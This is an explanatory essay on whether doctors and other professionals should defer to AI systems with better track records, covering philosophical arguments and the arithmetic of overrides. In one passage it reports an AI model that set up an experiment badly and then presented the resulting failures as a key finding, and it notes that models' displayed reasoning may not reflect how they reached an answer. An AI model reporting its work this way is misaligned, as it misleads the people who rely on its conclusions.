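# When professionals defer to better-performing AI: delegation, relinquishment and dependence

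## Delegation, relinquishment and dependence: what the words mean

Doctors, judges and other professionals increasingly work with AI systems that do parts of their job better than they do. In most of these arrangements, the system makes a recommendation and the professional has the final say. The two usually agree, so who decides matters mainly when they don't. How professionals handle those disagreements over months and years determines whether they still have the final say in practice.

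A radiologist on call at night might have to advise a surgeon who is operating on a patient with a bowel tumour. The surgeon has scanned the liver with an ultrasound probe to check for spread, and the images show a spot a few millimetres wide. The radiologist reads it as a harmless cyst, but the hospital's AI system, which has been right more often than the hospital's radiologists on spots of this kind, classifies it as cancer. The surgeon needs an answer within minutes, and nobody else on duty can read the images or test a sample. A wrong answer could lead the surgeon to remove healthy liver unnecessarily or leave cancer in the patient.

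If she tells the surgeon to leave the spot alone, she overrides the system. An override is a professional's decision to act against the system's recommendation. If she tells the surgeon to cut because the system's answer is "cancer," she defers to it. Deference means adopting the system's answer over one's own because the system gave it. She does not defer if the warning makes her look again and she changes her mind because of an irregular edge she had missed.

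Delegation, relinquishment and dependence describe the arrangement around individual decisions to override or defer. The same radiologist can pass through all three without any change to her contract.

Delegation means handing a task to a system while keeping both the authority and the ability to take it back. For example, in a radiologist's first year with an AI system, the system classifies every liver scan, but she also reads each one and writes her own finding when she disagrees. If the system broke down, she would carry on alone, more slowly.

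Relinquishment is giving up the final say. A hospital can do this openly, with a rule that the system's classification stands for spots below a certain size. It can also happen without a rule, when the person who holds the final say never uses it. By her third year, the radiologist opens the system's result first, and when her own impression differs, she assumes she has missed something. She still signs every report, but none departs from the system's classification. The reports alone would not prove much, because a doctor who read each scan carefully and was willing to overrule the system would have signed the same ones if she happened to agree with it every time.

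Dependence means being unable to do the task, or to judge the system's answer, without the system. When a software fault takes the system offline for a morning in her sixth year, the doctor finds she can no longer confidently tell cysts from tumours. She still has the title, the signature and the right to overrule the system that she had in year one. How often and how quickly real doctors become dependent is an empirical question.

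Relinquishment and dependence can also occur separately. The day after a hospital adopts its rule, its radiologist is still fully skilled, so the hospital has relinquishment without dependence. A trainee who has never read a liver scan unaided may overrule the system often, and badly, which is dependence without relinquishment. The difference matters because a hospital can restore a radiologist's authority with a memo, but lost skill returns only with practice.

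### Where the question comes from

These are working definitions, and the literature uses the words more loosely. *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, by the philosopher and engineer Jason Millar and the law professor Ian Kerr, was the first paper to pose the question in this form, asking who should decide when a human expert and a machine with a better record disagree. It describes relinquishing control by delegating decisions, which does not distinguish the radiologist's first year from her third. Millar and Kerr use "relinquishment" to mean that people would keep the robots but give up some control. Bill Joy, former chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had used the word differently in *Wired* magazine in 2000, when he called for humanity to give up certain dangerous technologies, including robotics.

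Millar and Kerr presented the first version of their chapter at the inaugural We Robot conference in Miami in 2012, according to Kerr's note *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, and published it in 2016 in the collection *Robot Law*. They were prompted by Watson, the IBM question-answering computer that beat the two all-time champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM was already adapting Watson to cancer care, and Millar and Kerr expected its successors to become the experts whom doctors would consult first.

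Two features of Watson shaped Millar and Kerr's question. It could search far more medical literature than any doctor could read, and by their figure the volume of evidence was doubling every five years. Its programmers also could not predict its answers from the code, so a doctor who doubted an answer could not check it against a set of rules. A doctor with no time to examine the case for the answer had only Watson's past success to go on, and Millar and Kerr argue that this success is a strong reason to let the machine decide.

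Their chapter also reprints an early description of the slide into dependence, written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and previously quoted by Joy. Kaczynski imagined a society that never decides to hand over power but lets machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until it has "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions". In his account, dependence makes the loss of control permanent. Millar and Kerr do not forecast anything so extreme, but they think the basic logic is neither far-off nor far-fetched.

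### What "better-performing" can mean

The radiologist's case depends on the claim that the system has the better record. Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert when there is strong evidence that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with results "on average, better than the average human expert". Because this standard averages over both cases and experts, a system can meet it and still do worse on particular kinds of case, or worse than the best experts. (Watson exceeded this standard by beating the champions.) If the radiologist is among the best liver specialists in the country, a system that beats the average radiologist may well be worse than she is.

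Whether an AI system counts as "better-performing" can depend on which professionals it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) compared a system for finding cleft lip and palate before birth with senior and junior radiologists. The system roughly matched the senior radiologists and beat the junior ones, with a slightly higher rate of false alarms. For a hospital, the relevant comparison is with the radiologists on shift.

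Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports a larger gap, from a study in *Science*. Microsoft's system, which chooses its questions and tests step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 highly unusual and confusing cases. A general physician would often send such cases to a specialist. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the physicians and the system also worked in a controlled simulation.

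The mix of cases matters as much as the mix of doctors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system. The researchers then split the cases by difficulty.

| Cases | System alone | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (658) | 97.7% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
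| Hard (219) | 94.1% | 60.4% | 80.1% |
| Intermediate (219) | 99.1% | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| Easy (220) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Following the system rather than an unaided pathologist makes almost no difference on easy cases, but on hard ones the gap is more than 30 points. Part of that gap arises because the researchers defined hard cases as those the unaided pathologists tended to get wrong. The overall gap of 14.5 points is not affected by this definition. In the last column, pathologists who could see the system's answer still scored six points below the system, so they must sometimes have passed over a correct diagnosis.

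Whether a judgment is "more accurate" also depends on how a study defines the correct answer. In the liver case, a laboratory can establish the answer later if the surgeon removes the spot, but many studies have no such check. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) draws on 227 radiologists reading 324 chest X-ray cases and measures accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five expert radiologists. This is reasonable where no better answer exists, but a reader who disagrees with the panel counts as wrong even when the panel is mistaken.

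Finally, a track record can come from a test or from practice. The 2026 study closest to practice used real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians at three points between triage and admission, working from the same limited patient records that physicians had at the time. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians.

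The records were real and messy, which addresses a common complaint about medical benchmarks. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so no one acted on the model's diagnoses. The model also worked from text alone, while a doctor in the room sees and hears the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

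### Where AI stands against professionals in late 2026

The results above are all about diagnosis, and most of them favour AI. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. That advantage may be shrinking, since the Boston researchers found that the OpenAI model also did well at decisions about managing care.

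AI's advantage can disappear even within diagnosis. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult edge cases from real patients, which a postgraduate surgical trainee should be able to handle. The systems passed 21% of the 224 evaluations, and the best passed 8 of the 32 cases. Edge cases are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on a normal day in a clinic, and the OpenAI system tested, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, predates the company's GPT-6 models. But a doctor also sees edge cases, and she could not tell from a system's good average elsewhere that she was facing one.

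Outside medicine, the research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gives a model a task that employees do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the result on the points that would count for a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worse on those that required judgment.

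Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six next-generation models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, and again none met the standard for an employee. So a hospital or law firm that picks a system that tops a general ranking may still get one that falls short on its own work.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step. When a group removes the tasks that AI can do, it is less surprising that AI fails all the rest. An employee may also have good reason to delegate a chart to a model while distrusting the same model's research plan.

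### Disagreement and malfunction

Some conflicts between a professional and a system are easy to resolve. If the system outlines the patient's gallbladder and labels it a liver tumour, the radiologist ignores the label and reports a fault, however good the system's record is. Millar and Kerr give a real example, the *Jeopardy!* answer in which Watson placed Toronto in the United States. They set such errors aside and focus on genuine disagreements, in which each side has a rationale and neither has made an obvious error.

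The Boston study included one such case. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs had improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the drug was not working. The model's suspected diagnosis, based on the records, was heart inflammation caused by a history of lupus (an autoimmune disease). Both explanations were sensible, and Michigan Public reports that the model's was right, but no one treating the patient had to choose between them.

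Other cases fall in between. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who inspected the set-up could see the mistake, but someone who read only the conclusion would have seen a confident claim with a reason attached, much like a colleague's opinion. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks this is increasingly the pattern. He argues that the newest model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors or invented facts. If so, fewer of a system's mistakes will resemble the Toronto example.

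A model's confident answer may not rest on the evidence that the professional and the model both have. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) states its finding in its title. In the same study, one reader sorted 22 cases, mostly confident wrong answers, into ambiguous cases, clear model failures and a remainder. The distinction between disagreement and malfunction is therefore usable, but the reader drew it afterwards, knowing which answers were wrong.

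The radiologist has no such advantage. Millar and Kerr concentrate on urgent decisions because, when there is no time to examine either rationale, a blunder and a reasonable difference of opinion can look the same to the professional. In both cases, she may feel that the evidence is clearly on her side. The radiologist can point to the smooth outline of the spot. The system supplies a label and perhaps a probability, and in the minutes before the surgeon needs an answer, she cannot find out whether its output is based on something in the image she has missed.

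## Should a professional follow the system with the better record?

Millar and Kerr think the radiologist should follow the system and tell the surgeon to cut, because the system has the better record and she cannot check its reasons in time.

### The pull of the evidence

Millar and Kerr start from evidence-based practice, the principle that a professional ought to choose whichever option the best evidence favours. A pharmacist who follows it recommends acetaminophen for a high fever rather than a less effective drug. They apply the same principle to the choice between a doctor and a machine. They reserve the word "expert" for robots with strong evidence of better average results, so anyone who calls a robot an expert already has evidence for letting it decide. They call this the "normative pull" of evidence. They conclude that an expert robot should have authority over the decision, rather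 than provide one more piece of information for a doctor to consider.

Millar and Kerr argue that a machine can be an expert rather than only a tool, because expertise shows in results. Nobody could fully explain Watson's success from its code, just as scientists often fail to reproduce an experiment from the written method alone because the instructions leave out part of the skill. Human experts can usually explain their decisions, but on this account the explanations are examples of expertise rather than tests of it.

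It is harder to defend the step from treating a system's track record as evidence to giving the system authority over the decision. Millar and Kerr quote a definition of evidence-based medicine in which a good decision combines the doctor's own expertise with the best outside research. A track record is outside research, so the doctor could weigh it alongside her own judgment instead of deferring to it, unless adding her judgment makes the results worse. Millar and Kerr try to show that it does by going through the possible outcomes.

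### Is a successful override just luck?

The cases left to settle are those in which the doctor and the robot disagree. When both are right, nobody complains, and when both are wrong, Millar and Kerr consider the doctor at least as blameworthy as the robot.

Suppose the spot is cancer, as the system's answer implies. If the radiologist follows the system, the surgeon removes a tumour, and she can justify trusting a machine to a patient who asks, because it does better than doctors on spots like this. If she overrides the system, the surgeon leaves the cancer in, and the patient may ask why she preferred the less reliable source. She can reply that the image clearly showed a cyst, but Millar and Kerr point out that experts who disagree tend to think the evidence is clearly on their own side.

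If the spot turns out to be a cyst and she has followed the system, the patient loses healthy liver unnecessarily. Millar and Kerr still consider the decision justified, because the evidence favoured it at the time. They expect resistance, since people may forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a machine's. But they do not accept that fear of machine errors justifies a policy that produces more errors overall.

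If she overrides the system, the patient keeps a healthy liver and she looks like the better expert. Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, the philosophical term for cases in which credit or blame for an act depends on something the person did not control. She and a colleague whose override leaves a cancer behind were in the same position when they decided. Both were convinced, short of time and facing a system with a better record. Her success gives neither of them a rule for next time, just as a patient's recovery doesn't show that the doctor was right to prescribe the less effective drug.

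A radiologist who accepted this argument would keep her right to override the system but, except when it obviously malfunctioned, would never find a good reason to do so. She would have relinquished the decision even though no rule required her to.

The argument holds only if nothing she knows at the time helps her predict which overrides will succeed. Millar and Kerr make this plausible by choosing cases in which there is no time to compare reasons. But she might have other guides. Suppose her overrides usually proved right when she had seen an earlier scan that the system lacked, and usually proved wrong otherwise. She could then override only when she had seen such a scan, and her successes under that rule would be due to skill. Whether professionals have such guides is an empirical question that can't be settled by arguing about what evidence requires.

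### A decision without an explanation

Millar and Kerr concede that following the better record has a drawback. Suppose the hospital follows the system, the surgeon removes healthy tissue, and the patient asks what went wrong. A human expert could describe what she saw, and other experts could judge her reasoning. If nobody can explain the system's answer, the hospital can cite only the system's record. Millar and Kerr call this a paradox, because a hospital that insists on evidence ends up making decisions without evidence about the particular patient. One of them is deeply sympathetic to fictional doctors such as Gregory House, who would trust human intuition instead, but both admit that this is little help if the system is right in nine out of ten such cases and the human in seven.

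The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because a record can justify a policy without explaining each result. Doctors already prescribe drugs based on trials without being able to say why a drug failed a particular patient. But relying on such a system can make it harder to learn from errors. When a radiologist misreads an irregular edge, she and her colleagues can learn to look for it. Millar and Kerr note that when a Watson-like system makes an error, programmers may find no bug to fix, and they may hesitate to change the code in case the system's other answers get worse.

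### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have had much the same argument about human experts. A patient who disagrees with a specialist can set his own reasons aside (preemption) or weigh them together with the specialist's opinion (the total-evidence view). The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for authorities that tell people what to do, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. As Jäger (2016) summarises Zagzebski's thesis in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, someone who learns that an authority believes something should adopt the belief and replace all her earlier reasons on the question with the fact that the authority believes it.

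The main argument for following the system with the better record is what Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the track-record argument, which he finds in both Raz and Zagzebski. If a source reliably outperforms someone, she is most likely to be right if she adopts its answers, and deferring only partly risks making her less accurate. On Millar and Kerr's figures, the system is right nine times out of ten and the radiologist seven, so on 100 scans the system would make 10 errors and the radiologist 30. If she followed the system on a random half of the scans and her own reading on the rest, she could expect 20 errors.

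But nobody who weighs evidence chooses at random. If the radiologist and the system made their errors independently, they would disagree on 34 of the 100 scans, with the system right on 27 of these and the radiologist on 7. The system would still be more likely to be right when they disagree, but it would be right on 79% of those scans rather than 90%. On the total-evidence view, the radiologist should side with the system and lower her confidence to match. On the preemption view, she should set her own reading aside and remain 90% confident. The difference may not matter to a surgeon who must decide now whether to cut or leave the spot, but it could matter a good deal to one who can wait for a laboratory test.

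Defenders of preemption have a better argument than the appeal to track records. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* describes a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her own experience suggests that Einstein was wrong, but he knew about such experiences too and was better at working out what they implied. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice, weighs it less well the second time, and moves at least slightly away from a judgment that already took it into account.

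Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, call this undercutting defeat. Suppose someone sees objects that look red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. Their looking red is no longer evidence that they are red, even though she hasn't learned that they are another colour. Similarly, they argue, an expert's verdict gives a layperson reason to believe that someone has evaluated her evidence better than she can, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly.

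If this is right about the radiologist, the figure of 79% is wrong, because it depends on her reading containing information that the system's answer does not. If the system has already extracted everything she can see in the scan, her disagreement adds no information, and she should stay at 90%. The two views therefore differ partly over how much of her evidence the system has already used, which is a question of fact.

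The comparison with Sara, a schoolgirl, and Einstein may not fit a radiologist who is right seven times in ten. She is an expert with a somewhat worse record than the system, so it is less obvious that departing from its answer would be irrational for her. Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, extends preemption to disagreements between equals, so he would not need a wide gap in expertise. But the more a professional knows, the more likely she is to have evidence that the other source lacks, and preemption does not apply to that evidence.

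### What preemption might lose

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that a user should let the output of a recognised AI authority replace her own reasons. He grants that the view has a special appeal, since some narrow systems never tire and answer more consistently than people do. But he rejects it because of three objections that philosophers had already raised about human experts and that he thinks are stronger against AI.

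One objection is that an authority can overlook reasons that a less expert person has, so information is lost if that person replaces her own reasons with the authority's judgment. Lange adds that a system's impressive statistics may lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Defenders of preemption can reply that it has limits. Grundmann restricts it to evidence that the expert has considered, so far as the other person can tell, so Sara could still use a new observation of her own. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a narrower thesis, which allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. This reply concedes a lot when the authority is an AI system, because a system that received only the scan cannot have evaluated the patient's history, his symptoms or anything the surgeon said on the phone.

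Another objection is entrenchment. People who have learned to trust a corrupt authority over their own reasons may never find out that it is corrupt. Lange thinks AI makes this harder to notice because a system shows no hesitation or self-doubt, but that is not true of every system. According to Millar and Kerr, Watson displayed its three leading answers on *Jeopardy!* with its confidence in each, and did not respond when none passed a threshold. Entrenchment is a more serious worry where nobody learns the true answer later. A hospital that sends removed tissue to a laboratory will eventually notice a run of healthy samples, but it may never learn about the tumours it left in other patients.

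Grundmann also responds to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that a person who has replaced all her reasons with an authority's verdict has no way to reject an absurd answer. Zagzebski gives the example of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She thinks the patient can stop treating the physician as an authority because the advice is outrageous, but Grundmann disagrees. In his view, once the physician's verdict has undercut the patient's medical reasons, the patient cannot use them to discredit the physician. The patient needs grounds from outside the physician's field, such as the disagreement of most other physicians or, for a larger dose, the physical impossibility of swallowing the pills.

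A radiologist can accept preemption for small spots and still reject a system's labelling of a gallbladder as a liver tumour, provided the system is no better than she is at recognising gallbladders. Preemption seems to rule this out, since all her grounds for rejecting the label are radiological. But Grundmann defines a field by its methods rather than its objects. An astrophysicist predicts a comet's return better than a layperson, yet is no better at seeing that it has arrived. A system can likewise be better than the radiologist at classifying small spots and no better at recognising a gallbladder.

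The third objection is that a doctor who adopts an opaque system's answer gives up her own reasons and gets no others in return. Lange thinks she becomes dependent on the system without understanding the case. Jäger argues that the problem is especially serious when the doctor and the system already agree. If a radiologist believes that a spot is a cyst because its outline is smooth, and the system also classifies it as a cyst, preemption requires her to stop believing it for the reason she understands and believe it instead because it is the system's answer.

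Grundmann replies that the replacement is normative. The radiologist can still see that the outline is smooth, but she may not count it as evidence on this question. This answers the complaint about a single case. It is less convincing as an account of her whole job, because a radiologist who may never count her own reading has little reason to keep making one.

### Four conditions for withholding deference

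Lange proposes that a professional treat the system's output as a contributory reason, to be combined with her own reasons. Under his two-step version of this rule, the professional withholds or revisits deference if any of four conditions is met, and otherwise defers. For the liver scan, the conditions might look like this.

| Condition | A case that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain | Developers validated the system on CT scans, and this image comes from an ultrasound probe |
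| Reliability undermining: evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Hospital records show that the system often mistakes cysts for tumours in patients with fatty livers |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | A liver specialist whose record matches the system's reads the spot as a cyst |
| Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The radiologist remembers a scan from five years ago with the same spot at the same size |

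The radiologist can check the first two conditions before any patient arrives, by reading the validation study and keeping a log of the system's errors. She can cite a conflicting authority only if a second expert is available. But she can claim novel evidence alone, in the moment, and this exception could easily override the default of deferring. A professional who disagrees with a system nearly always has a reason, and if the system is opaque, she often cannot tell whether its answer took that reason into account. She may even infer that it did not, because otherwise the system would have reached the same conclusion. If that is enough to justify an exception, every strong intuition counts as novel evidence.

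Grundmann argues against this inference. Experts do make mistakes, but he holds that a strong impression that an expert is wrong is not evidence of a mistake. He compares treating it as evidence to the reasoning of someone who has learned about the red lamp, but decides that her informant must have been lying because the objects look so vividly red. The informant might have lied, but the vividness is no evidence of it, because the lamp would produce the same impression. She needs some independent sign. By the same reasoning, the radiologist's certainty about the smooth outline does not show that the system missed the outline. Her reason should be judged by where it comes from, not by how strongly she feels it.

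A stricter version of the condition would count only information that was not among the system's inputs. The five-year-old scan would count if the system never received it, but the smooth outline would not. A hospital could settle most cases in advance. This version is imperfect because a system can receive an image and make little use of it, as the study of chest X-ray models that "do not always need the image" found. But that is a reason for the hospital to test what the system uses, not for each radiologist to assume that the system ignored the image whenever she disagrees with it.

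A hunch may or may not rest on evidence the system lacks. An experienced doctor may sense that something is off without being able to say what. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) count such trained "gut feeling" as valuable knowledge that advocates of deference neglect. If the hunch comes from the patient's colour or way of speaking, it is novel evidence in the strict sense, because a system that reads scans has no access to either. A hunch that comes from the scan is not novel evidence, and the doctor may be unable to tell which kind she has. A reasonable approach is to give a hunch more credit when she has examined the patient than when both she and the system have seen only the image, so the night radiologist's hunches would get less credit.

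Lange suggests that a user with novel evidence can give it to the system and ask for an updated assessment. If the radiologist supplies the old scan and the system still classifies the spot as cancer, its assessment now takes her evidence into account, and the case for deferring applies again. As systems take in more of the patient's record, fewer disagreements will qualify for the novel-evidence exception.

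In an ordinary case, where none of the conditions is met, Lange's radiologist defers, as she would under Grundmann's version of preemption, whose exceptions also cover evidence that the expert lacks and questions outside the expert's field. Lange describes the system's output as something to weigh together with her own reasons, but his rule contains no step at which she weighs them. If an exception applies, she stops deferring, but the rule doesn't specify what she should do next. The old scan might justify overriding the system, while a vague mention of cysts in the patient's family might justify only a second look. To choose between these responses, she needs an account of how much each reason counts, which the total-evidence view is supposed to provide and Lange's rule leaves out.

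The larger difference is in what the professional does before she answers. Lange expects professionals to stay alert to exceptions and therefore to keep their skills, whereas a strict preemptionist could check the system's domain and inputs without looking at the scan. This counts in Lange's favour only if professionals actually look. Someone who reads every scan carefully and then defers almost every time gets the same result as someone who skips the reading, but takes longer.

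Lange himself thinks few current systems have earned this kind of deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect the exceptions. He thinks narrowly focused medical imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation. Grundmann makes a similar allowance from the other side, accepting that an expert's verdict only partly undercuts other reasons when the evidence of expertise is weak or second-hand. The two positions are very close for a hospital that has bought a system because of a trial conducted elsewhere.

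### Peer, superior or instrument?

Writers on medical AI have argued more about how the doctor and the system compare than about preemption. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently and with similar confidence. As Pozzi and colleagues recount it, Grote and Berens find it hard to say how much weight the dermatologist should give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer. They still think deferring looks reasonable, because developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. That makes it something like a panel of colleagues, though it is likely to repeat the experts' shared mistakes, which a panel could correct through discussion.

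Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues also discuss, treat the system as the doctor's superior. They argue that a doctor who does her duty as a judge of evidence will adopt the system's verdict and thereby violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. Practical know-how may excuse her for departing from the verdict, but she has to make the case for doing so.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, think that accuracy alone cannot make a system a doctor's peer. When two doctors disagree, each has a reason to be less confident, and they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree on what further evidence they need. A doctor cannot have this kind of exchange with a diagnostic system. Techniques that show which features influenced its output help, but she has to interpret those features herself, using her own assumptions.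 If the system disagrees with her, she can neither confirm nor rebut its opinion, and she must still justify whatever she decides.

Kempt and Nagel illustrate this with a doctor who consults a colleague known for precision. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. They say we would not allow the doctor simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This may be right about responsibility, but it is doubtful as a point about evidence. If the colleague was a much better diagnostician, the accident does not make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct. Kempt and Nagel also set track records aside as a general consideration that does not apply to a specific disagreement. But a record on similar cases is relevant to this one unless something sets it apart, and Lange's conditions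 were meant to identify such exceptions.

Systems have since appeared that produce fluent reasons and respond to objections, but Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn against treating them as peers on that basis. The step-by-step reasoning that a language model displays can improve its answers, but it may not match the process that produced them, and users often see only a summary. They want developers to stop offering such reasons to users, which seems too strong for the radiologist's purposes. If a model's explanation mentions an irregular lower edge, she can look at that edge, and what she finds is evidence whether or not the model's answer depended on it. She should be more careful when she asks whether the system took the old scan into account, because a "yes" in its explanation does not show that it did.

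Lack and colleagues also describe the alternative of treating the system as an instrument. People don't normally regard a clock or a map as an authority, and they trust it as far as its design and their experience with it justify. A doctor who treats an AI system this way handles its answer like a laboratory result with a known error rate, and interprets it alongside everything else she knows. This is the total-evidence view applied to clinical practice. The track-record argument still applies, because an instrument that is right nine times in ten outweighs a doctor's judgment that is right seven times in ten when there is no other evidence. Calling the system an instrument mainly clarifies who is responsible for the decision.

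### When to ask another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second opinion from another physician if the system contradicts her diagnosis. She needs to do nothing further if the system confirms it. The rule spares doctors from routinely confirming each other's diagnoses, and it ensures that the people who settle a disagreement with the system can exchange reasons and share responsibility.

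The rule makes sense as a way of deciding when to use a second doctor's time. If the system errs in 10% of cases and the doctor in 30%, and their errors are independent, a diagnosis on which they agree would be right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the best available answer, the system's, would be right only 79% of the time. The rule is more doubtful as a way of deciding who is right. Suppose that the second physician is also right seven times in ten, makes errors independently, and sides with the first. The system would still be right in 62% of such cases, so a hospital that let the two doctors outvote it would do worse than one that followed it. The second physician adds most by finding something that a vote alone would not provide, such as a flaw in the first doctor's reasoning or a fact about the patient.

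The rule also depends on the doctor committing to a diagnosis before she sees the system's answer. In a short companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) anticipate that some doctors will want to see the system's answer first and could then work backwards to a diagnosis that matches it. The doctor and the system would then never disagree, so no second physician would be consulted. Kempt and Nagel suggest designing systems that respond only after the doctor has given a diagnosis, and appealing to professional ethics.

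Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule treats agreement and disagreement differently. They hold that the burden of proof is the same for both, because the doctor and the system may agree for different reasons and both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues, who include Jongsma and Sand, cite the term "false confirmation" for such mistaken agreement and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's belief in a mistake. The 95% figure partly answers this objection, but it assumes that the doctor's and the system's errors are independent. A system trained on radiologists' labels may miss the same things they do, in which case its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

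Pozzi and colleagues make the more basic objection that the debate assumes there is one right answer. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lungs and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced clinician, Dr Parker, would give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Guidelines do not settle the choice. The patient reports a bad experience with blood thinners, which the system has no way of knowing about. Both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. The disagreement might lead Dr Parker to choose a short course of the drug, which neither had recommended.

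They propose no standard procedure for such disagreements, and they think calling in a second physician could delay urgent treatment and add a third opinion to the dispute. Their example does not directly test the case for following a better system, since they stipulate that the system performs about as well as human clinicians. It also allows a compromise, whereas the surgeon with the liver patient has to cut or leave the spot. But it does show a limit of the track-record argument. A record counts right and wrong answers, so it needs cases in which people agree on what a right answer is. Grundmann limits preemption in the same way, and does not apply it where different answers to the same evidence could be equally rational. Whether a spot is cancer has one correct answer, and a system can have a better record of finding it. But how much risk of bleeding a 75-year-old should accept to avoid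 another clot depends partly on what that patient wants.

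## When overriding a better system improves the result

A professional who sometimes overrides a better system can get better results than the system alone, but only if she chooses the right cases. Simple arithmetic shows how good her choices have to be, and studies of judges, doctors and social workers give some idea of how often professionals choose that well.

### The arithmetic of overriding

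Suppose the radiologist and the system each classify 1,000 spots as cancer or cyst. The system is right on 900 and she is right on 700, the same proportions as before. Their errors are independent.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 630 | 70 |
| Radiologist wrong | 270 | 30 |

They disagree in 340 cases, and the system is right in 270 of these, the same 79% as before.

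If she always defers, the hospital gets 900 correct answers. If she overrides in a random half of the disagreements, she corrects 35 of the system's errors but replaces 135 of its correct answers with wrong ones, and the total falls to 800. If she overrides only 60 times and is right in 40 of those cases, the total rises to 920, more than either could achieve alone. The most she could reach is 970, by overriding in exactly the 70 cases where she is right and the system is wrong.

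Each right override adds a correct answer and each wrong one removes a correct answer, so overriding improves the total only if more than half of her overrides are right. This threshold is the same however accurate she and the system are, but their accuracy determines how hard that is to achieve. She is right in only 21% of their disagreements, so to get above 50% she needs some sign that is about four times as common in the disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. In the 920 example she does considerably better, overriding in 57% of the disagreements where she is right and only 7% of those where she is wrong.

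As the system improves, overrides must be more selective to improve the result. Against a system that is right 95% of the time, the radiologist would be right in only 35 of 320 disagreements. If she still overrode the system in 57% of the disagreements where she was right and 7% of those where she was wrong, she would make about 20 right overrides and 21 wrong ones. A software update could therefore turn a useful habit of overriding into a slightly harmful one, without any change in her skill.

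### Shared errors

Assuming independent errors may overstate how many of the system's mistakes the radiologist can correct, because the two may tend to err on the same cases. In every row of the table, the system gets 900 answers right and she gets 700. Only the number of cases they both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | System right when they disagree | Accuracy when they agree | Best possible total with overrides |
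|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent) | 340 | 79% | 95% | 970 |
| 60 | 280 | 86% | 92% | 940 |
| 90 | 220 | 95% | 88% | 910 |

In the bottom row, the radiologist could correct at most 10 of the system's 100 errors, even if she knew exactly when to override. The other 90 never show up as disagreements. A hospital that tracked only disagreements would see them fall from 340 to 220 and might conclude that things were going well.

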